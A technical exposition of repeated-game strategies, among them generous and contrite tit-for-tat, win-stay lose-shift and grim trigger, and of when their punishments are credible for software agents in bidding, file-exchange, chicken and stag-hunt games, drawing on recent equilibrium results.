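In the stag hunt, a player never gains by defecting on a cooperator, so the probability of forgiving needs no upper limit. In the bidding game, a rival that alternates between undercutting and holding its price sets a tighter limit than one that always undercuts. Against an agent that forgives with probability q = 0.4, the alternating rival averages 3.1 a round and the constant undercutter averages 2.6.

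Molander concludes that generosity need not expose a player to exploitation. Below these limits, that is true in the sense that no counterpart gains by defecting, but the generous agent may still do badly against a rival that defects regardless. With q = 1/3, a bidding agent earns an average of 0.67 a round against a rival that always undercuts it, while tit-for-tat would earn 1 a round after the first.

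### Forgiveness and credible punishment

Forgiveness can also solve the credibility problem that defeats tit-for-tat. In the file exchange, sending a file costs c now. Against a generous tit-for-tat player it raises the chance of receiving a file next round from q to 1, which is worth δ(1 − q)b. The two amounts are equal when

q = 1 − c/(δb),

or about 0.63 with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Sending and refusing are then equally good after every history. An injured agent can expect a total of 20 whether it forgives or punishes, so it is willing to do either with whatever probability its rule prescribes. Two agents that use this q are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Tit-for-tat, which is the case q = 0, achieves this only at δ = c/b, whereas a designer can find a suitable q for any δ above c/b. The negative result of Kalai and colleagues does not apply to a rule that randomises.

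The balance is delicate. The table gives the other player's incentives at δ = 0.9, when steady sending is worth 20.

| q | What each refusal costs the player who refuses | Total from always refusing | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 1.70 | 3.0 | Always send |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 16.5 | Always send |
| 0.63 | 0 | 20.0 | Anything |
| 0.70 | −0.19 | 21.9 | Always refuse |

When both agents use the same rule, the second column shows both how much an offender loses by refusing and how much an injured agent loses each time it punishes. The two losses are always equal in this game because a refusal has the same effect on future play whatever the reason for it. Stronger deterrence therefore makes punishment less credible. At q = 0.63, punishment is fully credible, but the other side no longer gains anything by sending. A counterpart that never sends still collects 20, while the generous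 agent, which keeps sending files 63% of the time, ends up with about −6.7.

A designer who doesn't know δ exactly should therefore err toward too little forgiveness. If δ might be as low as 0.8, the formula gives q = 0.58. If δ turns out to be 0.9, an offender loses about 0.125 each time it refuses, so the rule still deters. The injured agent loses the same amount by punishing, compared with 1.7 under tit-for-tat. The threat isn't strictly credible, but an agent would need very little extra motivation to carry it out.

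### Two rates of forgiveness

No single q works this way for the bidding agents. If an agent held its price last round, its rival will certainly hold its price now, so undercutting gains the agent 2 immediately. If the agent undercut last round, the rival will hold its price only with probability q, so undercutting gains the agent 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, on average. The future loss from undercutting is the same in both cases, because the rival's next move depends only on what the agent does this round, not on what the rival does. For that loss to equal both gains, q would have to be 1, but a rival that always forgives imposes no loss.

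The solution is to let the probability of forgiving depend on one's own last move as well as the other player's. In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ely and Välimäki (1999) built equilibria from randomising rules of this kind. They chose the probabilities so that the other player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whether the player using the rule is about to cooperate or defect.

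*Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) describes its rule as a machine with a cooperative state and a punishing state. A defection moves the machine to the punishing state with some small probability, and cooperation moves it back with another probability. The same indifference conditions also allow a rule closer to generous tit-for-tat. This second rule always returns cooperation and forgives defection at two different rates. For the bidding agents at δ = 0.9, the probabilities of cooperating are as follows.

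| My last move | Other's last move | Two-state rule | Tit-for-tat with two rates of forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperated | Defected | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Defected | Cooperated | 0.06 | 1 |
| Defected | Defected | 0 | 0.63 |

Against the rule in the last column, an agent's total is 30 when the rival is about to hold its price and 27 when the rival is about to undercut. In the first case, undercutting earns 5 now and 0.9 × (0.26 × 30 + 0.74 × 27) = 25 later, for the same total of 30. In the second case, holding the price earns 0 now and 0.9 × 30 = 27 later, while undercutting earns 1 now and 26 later. Both choices always give the agent the same total, so punishing and forgiving are both acceptable. The two forgiveness rates are 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)) and 1 − (P − S)/(δ(R − S)). In a donation game they are equal, and the rule is ordinary generous tit-for-tat.

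Under the two-state rule, agents punish rarely but for a long time. When only one agent is in the punishing state, the other enters it before the first leaves about two times in three. Both then undercut forever unless another error occurs. Under the rule with two rates of forgiveness, agents punish more often but recover quickly, so it is a better default.

Indifference is especially useful when agents can't be sure what their counterparts have seen. If one agent misreads a bid, its rival doesn't know that a punishment is coming, and under an ordinary strategy would have to estimate the chance of one. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines a belief-free equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy for the rest of the game is a best reply whatever the other player has privately observed. A player that is indifferent in both of its rival's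 states automatically meets this condition.

Ely and Välimäki showed that the folk theorem still holds in the prisoner's dilemma when patient players observe each other privately, if their observations are accurate enough. For example, if each bidding agent misreads the other's move 1% of the time, independently of the other's errors, the two rates of forgiveness fall slightly, to 0.24 and 0.62, and each agent can expect to average 2.98 a round. Ely and colleagues found that in most other games, belief-free equilibria support many, but not all, of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

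### The objection to exact indifference

If an agent would do equally well by punishing always or never, it has no obvious reason to punish with a probability of exactly 0.74. The standard defence of random play, due to John Harsanyi, is that the randomness need not be deliberate. Small payoff differences that only the player can see may decide each move, so the result looks random to everyone else. Game theorists call this purification.

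The defence is harder to sustain for generous tit-for-tat. Suppose the cost of sending a file varies slightly around 1 and only the sender knows its current value. At q = 0.63 an agent would send when the cost was a little low and refuse when it was a little high, whether or not its counterpart had just refused, because the counterpart's last move does not affect the comparison between sending and refusing. The agent would no longer be reciprocating. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) shows that, for almost all distributions of small private payoff shocks, Ely and Välimäki's rules with one-round memory cannot be approximated by equilibria of the game with shocks that use the same short memory. If players may use unlimited memory in the game with shocks, every equilibrium in which they always randomise can be approximated, but this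 loses the simplicity that made the rules attractive as defaults.

Indifference also leaves a population open to other strategies. An agent that never sends files does as well against generous tit-for-tat at q = 0.63 as the generous agents do against each other. Against another refuser, it gets 0, while a generous agent would get about −6.7, so refusers can spread. Heller (2017) proves more generally, in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, except for some that repeat equilibria of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that defect whenever defecting is optimal can displace the original population, and permanent defectors can then displace those agents.

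The probabilities also depend on the discount factor δ, and Cavounidis and colleagues showed that no rule of this kind remains an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma across a range of δ. There is also little evidence that people play this way. Heller cites an experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama in which participants retaliated more severely when they could observe each other more accurately. In belief-free equilibria, they would retaliate less severely, because a milder punishment is enough to deter when the signal is more reliable.

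Defenders can answer that some forms of cooperation are impossible without indifference. Cavounidis and colleagues, drawing on work by Hitoshi Matsushima, explain that if errors are private and independent and nobody randomises, a player's observations carry no information about whether its opponent expects a reward or a punishment. The player therefore can't have a reason to reward in one case and punish in the other, and will do so only if it is indifferent between rewarding and punishing. Heller also reports a result by Sugaya and Takahashi that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players observe each other. Combined with Heller's own theorem, this leaves permanent defection as the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that survives both kinds of disturbance.

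For software agents, the purification objection has less force than the other two. A programmer can write a probability of 0.74 into an agent, and an indifferent agent loses nothing by following it. The programmer still has to estimate δ and the error rate, and other programmers may deploy agents that refuse to randomize this way. Agents that can report what they received may not need to be indifferent between their moves. Heller notes that some equilibria with communication give players strict reasons to follow their strategies and leave them indifferent only about whether to report truthfully. These equilibria pass a weaker test of evolutionary stability. Two agents that exchange file receipts every round would be in a similar position if the receipts arrive reliably.

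### All reactive equilibria in additive games

Generous tit-for-tat belongs to a larger family of rules. In June 2026 Lesigang and colleagues characterised every reactive rule that forms a symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same rule, in repeated additive games with any finite number of moves. The theorem does not include discounting or require threats to be credible.

A reactive rule is an equilibrium exactly when there is some set S of moves that meets four conditions:

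1. In reply to any move in S, the rule plays only moves in S.
2. If long-run play between two copies depends on how they start, their opening moves lead them to play within S.
3. Against the rule, a player who repeats any one move in S for ever earns the same as with any other move in S.
4. A player who repeats a move outside S for ever earns no more than that.

The smallest such set contains the moves the rule uses against itself. The proof relies on additivity. A player's payoff against a reactive rule is the average of the payoffs it would get by repeating each move, weighted by how often it uses that move. This also holds when the player is a copy of the rule. A weighted average equals its highest component only if all the weight is on components with that value, so an equilibrium rule can't use an inferior move against itself.

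In the file exchange, with two moves, the theorem gives three classes.

| Moves used against itself | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Send | Always send after the other sends; send with probability at most 2/3 after a refusal | Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/2 |
| Refuse | Never send after a refusal; send with probability at most 1/3 after the other sends | Always refuse |
| Both | Send with a probability 1/3 higher after the other sends than after a refusal | Send with probability 5/6 or 1/2 |

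Rules of the last kind are called equalizers because every opponent earns the same against them. Against the example rule, a player gets 3 × 5/6 − 1 = 1.5 by always sending and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 by always refusing. Boerlijst and colleagues described such rules, and "equal pay" in their title refers to this property.

The theorem's limit on the probability of forgiving is 1 − c/b, or 2/3, but at δ = 0.9 the limit is lower, at 0.63. If an agent forgives with probability 2/3 at that δ, a counterpart that always refuses gets 3 in the first round and an average of 2 in each later round. Its total is 21, more than the 20 it would get by sending every round. The first class also includes ordinary tit-for-tat, which requires a punishment that patient agents would rather not carry out.

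Lesigang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a donation game that has a moderately cooperative third move. In the file exchange, this move could be a summary that costs the sender 0.5 and brings the receiver 2. An agent that always answers a file with a file is in equilibrium if its replies are worth, on average, at most 2.5 to its partner after a summary and at most 2 after a refusal. It can therefore answer every refusal with a summary. If the third move is instead harmful, costing the sender 0.5 and the receiver 2, the agent could forgive a refusal 80% of the time, provided it inflicted the harm the other 20%. A harsher threat allows more forgiveness, but the Nash condition doesn't require that an injured agent be willing to accept the 0.5 loss to carry it out.

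To see which of these equilibria might arise through learning, the researchers simulated populations of 100 players who imitated successful strategies, with new reactive rules appearing at random over 100 million steps. The moderate move reduced the player's own payoff by 0.5 and produced a benefit of 2, while full cooperation reduced it by 1 and produced a benefit that ranged from 2.2 to 4. When the benefit of full cooperation was low, equilibria that use only the moderate move were the most common. As it rose, fully cooperative equilibria replaced them. Other classes were rare at every benefit level. At a benefit of 3.5, new random rules invaded the moderate and fully cooperative equilibria about equally often, but the cooperative ones were much more common because random variation produced them more easily.

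In the simulations, newcomers invaded equalizers over all three moves more often than any other class of rule, even though these equalizers have as many free parameters as rules that use only one move against themselves. This fits Heller's conclusion about indifference, although the simulations leave out discounting and private errors. A random rule almost never satisfies an exact equality, so Lesigang and colleagues counted rules that nearly met the conditions.

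### Beyond additive payoffs

Baklanov asks a similar question about all symmetric games with two moves, additive or not. He considers rules that cooperate with some probability strictly between 0 and 1 after either move by the other player, and again averages payoffs without discounting. His theorem lists seven combinations of payoffs under which such rules form a Nash equilibrium. All four example games have one of these combinations, but the kind of rule depends on whether R + P is larger or smaller than T + S.

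| Game | (R + P) − (T + S) | Equilibria in which the players respond to each other's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | Cooperate more after cooperation; the most cooperative approach generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 |
| Donation game | 0 | Equalizers; the most cooperative approach generous tit-for-tat with q = 2/3 |
| Chicken | −2 | Cooperate more after cooperation; the most cooperative approach generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/2 |
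| Stag hunt | 3 | Cooperate less after cooperation |

In the stag hunt, by contrast, an agent whose partner reciprocates does best by reporting for the joint job either always or never. Mixing the two moves could do as well only if the partner did the reverse of reciprocating. Two agents that always report for the joint job are still in equilibrium, but they aren't on Baklanov's list because they don't randomise.

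Being on the list is not a recommendation. In one of Baklanov's example games, cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation yields 19. Yet the game has an equilibrium in random reactive rules where each player gets only 5.2.

Baklanov also allows a player to deviate only to another reactive rule or to a fixed move. This restriction is harmless in additive games, where repeating one move is always among the best replies, but it matters for the bidding agents. In one of their equilibria, each agent holds its price with probability 5/7 after the other held and 2/7 after the other undercut, and both earn 2.25 a round. No reactive rule does better against this one, but a rival that remembers its own last bid can earn about 2.36 by alternating, undercutting when the agent is likely to hold its price and holding when the agent is likely to undercut.

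## Rules that also use one's own last move

Tit-for-tat gives an injured agent no good way to punish. The other agent responds only to its opponent's last move, so retaliation provokes it just as an unprovoked defection would. If both agents also considered their own last moves, they could treat retaliation differently from a first offence. Win-stay-lose-shift, grim trigger and contrite tit-for-tat all do this, and each makes punishment credible in several of the four example games over a range of discount factors.

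The one-shot deviation test works for all three. Jones and Zhang (2004), in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games*, consider players who base their moves on a summary of the past that they can update each round using only the latest moves. They prove that if a player's opponents use such a summary, the player has a best reply that uses the same one. Two rules that use it are then subgame-perfect exactly when no one-shot deviation, at any value of the summary, raises the deviating player's payoff. The last pair of moves is such a summary, and so are the two standings in contrite tit-for-tat, since the old standings and the latest moves determine the new ones.

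### Win-stay, lose-shift

When two agents both play win-stay, lose-shift, their next moves are always the same. Both cooperate if their last moves matched and defect if those moves differed.

| Last round | Payoffs if I follow the rule | Payoffs if I depart once | Following is at least as good when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves matched | R, R, R, … | T, P, R, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) |
| Moves differed | P, R, R, … | S, P, R, … | δ ≥ (S − P)/(R − P) |

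The second row shows why the injured agent is willing to punish. If it cooperates instead, it gets S and delays the recovery, because the two moves differ again and both agents must still defect for a round before they can cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma P is larger than S, so the second condition holds at any δ.

The first condition is stricter. A defector gains T − R immediately, then gets P instead of R for a single round. A δ below 1 can satisfy the condition only if R − P is larger than T − R, which means 2R > T + P.

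*Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) finds the same limit with a different method. It compares the long-run payoffs of memory-one rules that don't randomise, when players make rare errors. Win-stay, lose-shift is the best reply to itself if the payoff a player gives up by cooperating is at most half of the benefit it brings. In the file exchange, it is a third. Under the same errors, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, and the best reply to that is to always defect.

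### Grim trigger and contrite tit-for-tat

The earlier reasoning about grim trigger gives two general conditions. When T is larger than R, the threat deters defection if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The players are willing to carry it out if P ≥ S.

In contrite tit-for-tat, each player starts in good standing, loses it by defecting without justification, and regains it by cooperating. The rule has four cases, one for each combination of the two players' standings.

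| My standing | Other's standing | Payoffs if I follow the rule | Payoffs if I depart once | Following is at least as good when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | R, R, R, … | T, S, R, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) |
| Good | Bad | T, R, R, … | R, R, R, … | T ≥ R |
| Bad | Good | S, R, R, … | P, S, R, … | δ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) |
| Bad | Bad | R, R, R, … | T, S, R, … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) |

Under plain tit-for-tat, punishing an offender starts a feud. Here the offender accepts the punishment, and cooperation resumes in the next round whether or not the injured agent punishes. The injured agent therefore needs to consider only the current round, and it prefers to defect whenever T exceeds R. The offender accepts the punishment because defecting again would only postpone it by a round.

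### Four rules in four games

With the payoffs of the four examples, the conditions give the following ranges of δ at which each rule is subgame-perfect.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma (bidding) | Donation game (files) | Chicken (machine slot) | Stag hunt (joint job) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | None | 1/3 only | None | None |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | None | 1/2 or more | 1/3 or more | Any |
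| Grim trigger | 1/2 or more | 1/3 or more | None | Any |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2/3 or more | 1/3 or more | 1/2 or more | None |

Every rule fails somewhere, and only the donation game suits them all.

Win-stay, lose-shift fails in the bidding game because its punishment is too mild. An agent that undercuts gains 5 − 3 = 2, then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in the one round of mutual undercutting that follows. Because the loss comes a round later, the threshold discount factor is exactly 1, and the rule fails for any δ below that. If mutual undercutting gave each agent 0.5 instead of 1, the rule would be credible for any δ of at least 0.8.

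Grim trigger fails in chicken because S is larger than P, so an agent would rather give way and get 1 than keep insisting and get 0. Win-stay, lose-shift also requires mutual insistence, but only for one round, after which the agent gets 3 in every round. By insisting in that round, the agent gives up 1 now but returns to 3 one round sooner, which is worth 3δ, so it carries out the punishment if δ is at least 1/3.

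Contrite tit-for-tat fails in the stag hunt because R is larger than T. If an agent's counterpart fails to show up one day and reports the next, the agent is supposed to take the small job on the second day and earn 3. It would earn 4 by reporting too, and later rounds don't make up the difference. Tit-for-tat fails for the reasons already derived.

Some of these cells depend only on the type of game, while others depend on the exact payoffs. Grim trigger is never credible in chicken, and contrite tit-for-tat is never credible in a stag hunt where R exceeds T. Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the four that can be credible in all three types, but it is not credible in a prisoner's dilemma with a large temptation payoff.

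No deterministic rule with one round of memory can be a credible cooperative default in all four games. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen such rules in a model where two players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, this process can settle with both players using the same rule only if that rule is grim trigger, permanent defection, or win-stay, lose-shift, for the ranges of δ given above. For the bidding agents, this leaves grim trigger as the only cooperative rule, and grim trigger fails in chicken.

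Jones and Zhang also allowed the two players to use different rules. They found six pairs of deterministic memory-one rules that are subgame-perfect in some prisoner's dilemma, but only the same three remain so over a range of discount factors. Against most of the sixteen rules, the best reply is always to defect, however patient the player is. Tit-for-tat is unusual because the best replies to it are highly cooperative, yet it is rarely a best reply itself. Jones and Zhang point out that tit-for-tat's power depends on the other player knowing, or being able to learn, how it will respond, and that equilibrium analysis assumes this knowledge.

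Randomising can make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium in the bidding game. Jones and Zhang's list of equilibria includes a version that returns to cooperation after mutual defection only with some probability, which makes the punishment last longer on average. At δ = 0.9, that probability can be 0.84. Undercutting a cooperative rival is then worth about 29.5 in total, compared with 30 for holding the price, and after mutual undercutting, holding and undercutting are both worth 29.1. But the probability has to fit δ, as in generous tit-for-tat, so this rule cannot be a Blackwell equilibrium in the bidding game.

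### Recovering from one mistake

Suppose two agents following the same rule have been cooperating and one of them defects by accident in round 1. Neither makes another mistake. In each cell of the table, the first letter is the move of the agent that made the mistake.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
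| 2 | C, D | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | D, D | C, C |

Under tit-for-tat, the two agents take turns defecting until another mistake, and under grim trigger they defect forever. Under the other two rules, they return to cooperation in round 3 after one round of punishment. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak note in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that win-stay, lose-shift is the only memory-one rule that maintains mutual cooperation, answers a defection with at least one defection, and restores cooperation between two copies after at most one round.

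The two rules that recover from a slip divide the loss differently. Two rounds of cooperation would have brought each bidding agent 6. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the agent that slipped gets 5 + 1 = 6 and loses nothing, while its rival gets 0 + 1 = 1. The same arithmetic put the rule's threshold at 1. Under contrite tit-for-tat, the offender in effect compensates its rival by holding its price in round 2 while the rival collects 5, so each gets 5 in total.

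Each slip reduces the pair's combined payoff by 5 under win-stay, lose-shift and by 2 under contrite tit-for-tat. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, each agent's long-run average is about 2.95 a round under the first rule and 2.98 under the second, close to the 2.97 that generous tit-for-tat earns with q = 1/3. Two grim-trigger agents average little more than 1, because after the first slip they can return to cooperation only if both hold their prices by mistake in the same round.

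Contrition requires both agents to keep the same record of who is in good standing. Suppose neither agent undercuts, but B misreads A's bid as an undercut. B now believes that A is in bad standing and undercuts in return. A knows of no offence, so it records B as having lost good standing and undercuts in the following round. B treats that as a new offence. Each agent considers its own defections justified, and the two take turns undercutting as tit-for-tat players would. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from the same misreading. B undercuts once, both undercut in the next round because the moves differ, and then both return to the high price. Contrite tit-for-tat is therefore the better choice only where the agents can consult a common log, such as the city's published list of bids.

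### Partner strategies

Hilbe and colleagues use a different standard, based less on threats than on what a counterpart can gain. They call a rule a partner strategy if two copies of it earn the mutual-cooperation payoff R, and if no counterpart, however long its memory, can average more than R against it or reach R without the partner also getting R.

For memory-one rules, a partner must cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation. Let x be its probability of cooperating after it alone cooperated, y after it alone defected, and z after both defected. The published conditions, slightly rearranged, are

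(1 − δ + δz)(T − R) < δ(1 − x)(R − P)

(1 − δ + δy)(T − R) < δ(1 − x)(R − S)

If the first inequality holds, a counterpart that always defects earns less than R. If the second holds, a counterpart loses by defecting once and then cooperating until the rule cooperates with it again. A rule that never punishes has x = 1, which makes both right-hand sides zero, so it can't be a partner when T exceeds R.

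For tit-for-tat, with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, the inequalities reduce to the thresholds for Nash equilibrium in the earlier analysis, so it is a partner in all four example games if δ is above 2/3. Win-stay, lose-shift has x = y = 0 and z = 1, and in the bidding game the first inequality fails at every δ. A rival that always undercuts meets a high price in every other round and earns 5, 1, 5, 1, …. At δ = 0.9 this is worth about 31.1, more than the 30 from cooperating, while the win-stay, lose-shift agent gets only 4.7. The rule therefore fails to deter undercutting in that game, which is a problem beyond credibility. In chicken, by contrast, grim trigger is a partner when δ is above 1/3, although its threat is never credible.

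Suppose x, y and z are drawn at random in the file exchange, with payoffs averaged over infinitely many rounds. About 71% of the rules that cooperate after mutual cooperation then satisfy both inequalities and so qualify as partners, but far fewer have a credible punishment.

Because the inequalities are strict, no version of generous tit-for-tat is both credible and a partner in the file exchange. Its punishment is credible only at the value of q where a counterpart earns as much by never sending as by always sending. A partner cannot use that value, because the generous agent gets less than R when the counterpart never sends. The same conclusion holds for plain tit-for-tat, which is the case q = 0. Grim trigger, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift can each be both credible and a partner in that game, because using their own past moves lets them make punishment worthwhile without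 making defection as profitable as cooperation.

Hilbe and colleagues contrast partners with rivals, which are rules that never earn less than their counterpart. When δ is below 1, no rule can be both. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, so it falls behind a permanent defector and may never make up the loss. Without discounting, that loss doesn't affect the long-run average payoff, and tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival.

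The inequalities assume that 2R is larger than T + S, but Chicken can easily break this assumption. If insisting against an agent that gives way brought 6 instead of 4, two scheduling agents that took turns would average 3.5 each, while two that always gave way would average 3. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes a memory-one rule for such games. If one agent insisted and the other gave way in the last round, each switches its move. If both made the same move, each chooses at random with equal odds. Once chance has made their moves differ, the two agents swap roles every round and reach the maximum average payoff.

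### Moving in turn

The file exchange might not be simultaneous. One agent may send a file, and the other may decide what to do only after seeing it. *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2026) cites such exchanges between donors and recipients as a setting where the usual simultaneous model can be insufficient.

*Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) gives the partner conditions for a donation game in which the players alternate and each remembers its own last move and the other's. A partner must cooperate after mutual cooperation and satisfy x ≤ 1 − cz/(b − c) and x ≤ 1 − cy/b. Apart from borderline cases, these conditions are the same as those for the simultaneous game without discounting. For the file exchange, the inequalities become x ≤ 1 − z/2 and x ≤ 1 − y/3, so win-stay, lose-shift and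 tit-for-tat both still qualify.

Nor does taking turns make tit-for-tat's punishment credible, because sending a file has the same cost and brings the same return as before.

Mistakes, however, have very different effects when agents alternate than when they move simultaneously. If one of two alternating tit-for-tat agents refuses by accident, each then copies the other's refusal, and neither sends another file until a second mistake. Win-stay, lose-shift loses its main advantage, which is that in the simultaneous game both agents return to cooperation in the same round. When they alternate, B responds to A's accidental refusal by refusing, because its own last move and A's differ. A then sees two refusals and sends. B refuses again because it has just refused a cooperator, and A refuses because it sent a file and got nothing back. B now sees two refusals and sends, but A refuses. The pattern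 of two refusals followed by one file repeats until another mistake interrupts it.

Contrite tit-for-tat still restores cooperation when agents alternate moves. After A accidentally refuses to send a file, B justifiably refuses in return, A sends a file and regains its good standing, and B sends the next. A memory-one rule can also recover if it cooperates whenever its own last move was a defection. With simultaneous moves, two agents using that rule would take turns defecting after a slip, starting with the agent that didn't slip. The best default can therefore depend on the timing of moves even when the payoffs stay the same.

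Sun and colleagues also let the benefit of cooperating depend on a shared resource. In their main example, the benefit is high after two cooperative moves in a row and low after any defection, and it recovers with some probability when the next player cooperates. If the high benefit exceeds the low one by more than the cost of cooperating, every rule that cooperates after mutual cooperation is a partner, including one that never punishes. A defector saves the cost but loses more than that by receiving the lower benefit at its counterpart's next move, so the counterpart doesn't need to punish it.

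The researchers then simulated populations that learned by imitation, with the cost of cooperation set to 1. Players cooperated 48% of the time when the benefit shifted between 2 and 1.5, compared with 28% when it was always 2 and 13% when it was always 1.5. Earlier studies had found that alternating and simultaneous players cooperate in similar ways when the game stays fixed. With a changing resource, alternating players usually cooperated less than simultaneous ones. The exceptions occurred when a fresh defection always degraded the resource and cooperation had only a low or moderate chance of restoring it at once.

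### Two or three rounds of memory

A designer can also give rules a longer memory. Extending it from one round to two raises the number of deterministic rules from 16 to 65,536, which makes a search like Usui and Ueda's much harder. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* therefore considers only rules that respond to the other player's last n moves. A player facing such a rule can do just as well by conditioning only on its own last n moves. Testing a rule against 16 fixed patterns of behaviour for n = 2, or at most 256 for n = 3, is enough to determine whether it is a partner.

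Most of these tests are redundant. For the donation game with n = 2, the only two that matter are against a counterpart that always defects and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting. In the file exchange without discounting, a partner must always send after two files and can send with probability at most 2/3 after two refusals. After one file and one refusal, the probability of sending, averaged over the two orders, can be at most 5/6. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, breaks this last condition. A counterpart that refuses every other time never triggers retaliation and averages 2.5 a round instead of 2.

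If a rule only counts defections among the last n moves, each defection must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). In the file exchange, an agent with three rounds of memory can send with probability 8/9 after one refusal, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. A single refusal lowers the refuser's chance of receiving a file by 1/9 in each of the next three rounds, for a total expected loss of 1, which equals what it saved by refusing. A longer memory thus lets an agent spread out a punishment and react less sharply to a single lost message without inviting exploitation.

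In evolutionary simulations, longer memories raised cooperation when rules could respond to the order of the other player's moves, but made almost no difference when rules could only count those moves.

These rules still ignore the agent's own moves, so Kalai and colleagues' negative result applies to those that don't randomise. Remembering two rounds does more for credibility when the memory includes both players' moves. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) studies players who take turns learning, as in Usui and Ueda's model, and finds equilibria among rules that remember two rounds.

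A two-round version of win-stay, lose-shift cooperates only if the two players' moves matched each other in both of the last two rounds. After a lone defection, two agents with this rule defect together twice and then resume cooperation. An agent that undercuts in the bidding game gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in each of the next two, so the rule deters undercutting if δ + δ² is at least 1, or δ is at least about 0.62. The rule passes the one-shot deviation test above the same threshold in the bidding game, from about 0.37 in the file exchange, from about 0.58 in chicken and at any δ in the stag hunt. It is therefore a credible default in all four games for agents with δ of 0.62 or more, unlike any of the rules in the earlier table.

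Its success still depends on these payoffs. If mutual undercutting yielded 2 a round instead of 1, a defector would lose less over two rounds of it than the 2 it had gained, at any δ below 1, so the punishment would have to last longer. A longer punishment is harder to sustain in chicken, where the agents get 0 for more rounds before cooperation returns. With three rounds of punishment, the scheduling agents would need a δ of about 0.69 instead of 0.58.

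## Matching concessions when offers vary in size

Agents that set prices, tariffs or shares of a surplus can cooperate by degrees. If one seller cuts its price by 10%, its rival can match the whole cut, half of it or none. A reaction function extends a reactive rule to such a range of actions by choosing an agent's next action based on the other agent's last one. Tit-for-tat is the reaction function that copies the last action exactly. When payoffs are additive, patient agents can make their punishments credible by copying only part of a cut.

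### One choice at a time

*Global Dynamics in Infinitely Repeated Games with Additively Separable Continuous Payoffs* (Kamihigashi and Furusawa, 2007) studies games in which two players each choose an action from an interval. A player's payoff in a round is u(own action) + v(other's action), where both functions are continuous, v is monotonic, and u has at most one peak. If the action is the probability of cooperating in a game with two moves, this additive form again requires R + P = T + S.

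Suppose an agent chooses s₁, s₂, … and its counterpart chooses r₁, r₂, …. The agent's discounted total is

u(s₁) + v(r₁) + δ[u(s₂) + v(r₂)] + δ²[u(s₃) + v(r₃)] + …

The agent cannot influence r₁. The other terms can be regrouped so that each of its actions stands next to the reply that follows it:

v(r₁) + [u(s₁) + δv(r₂)] + δ[u(s₂) + δv(r₃)] + …

Kamihigashi and Furusawa call each bracket an effective payoff. If the counterpart uses a reaction function f, then r₂ = f(s₁), r₃ = f(s₂) and so on, and every bracket has the form u(s) + δv(f(s)). The agent therefore faces the same small problem in every round, and the solution doesn't depend on earlier rounds.

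A reaction function is a best response after every history exactly when every action it could prescribe maximises u(s) + δv(f(s)). A rule that cooperates fully after some histories and less after others is therefore credible only if all those levels of cooperation are equally good.

Indifference curves show when this happens. Each curve joins the pairs of own action and reply that give an agent the same effective payoff. An agent facing f looks for the highest curve that f reaches, and in equilibrium f must lie on that curve at every action the agent's own rule might produce. From the second round onwards, play therefore stays on two curves, one for each agent. If f follows a single one of the agent's indifference curves everywhere, all the agent's actions give it the same effective payoff, so any rule is a best response.

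### Answering a cut with a smaller one

Suppose the agents in the file exchange can send any fraction x of a file, so that the sender loses x and the receiver gains 3x. At δ = 0.9, the sender's effective payoff is −x + 2.7y, where y is the fraction it gets back in the next round.

Against an agent that copies exactly, y equals x and the effective payoff is 1.7x, so the only best action is to send the whole file, whatever the counterpart has just done. If B sends 60% of a file, tit-for-tat requires A to send 60% in return, which gives A an effective payoff of 1.02. A would get 1.7 by sending everything, so its threat to copy the cut isn't credible.

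To leave the other agent indifferent, y must rise by 1/2.7, or about 0.37, for each unit that x rises. The indifference curve that passes through full cooperation is

y = 1 − 0.37(1 − x).

An agent with this reaction function responds to a cut with one 37% as large. In general, the fraction is c/(δb). Refusing to send a file saves 1 now and loses 0.37 × 3 × 0.9 ≈ 1 in the next round. Every action has the same effective payoff, 1.7, so an injured agent is willing to make the small cut that the rule prescribes.

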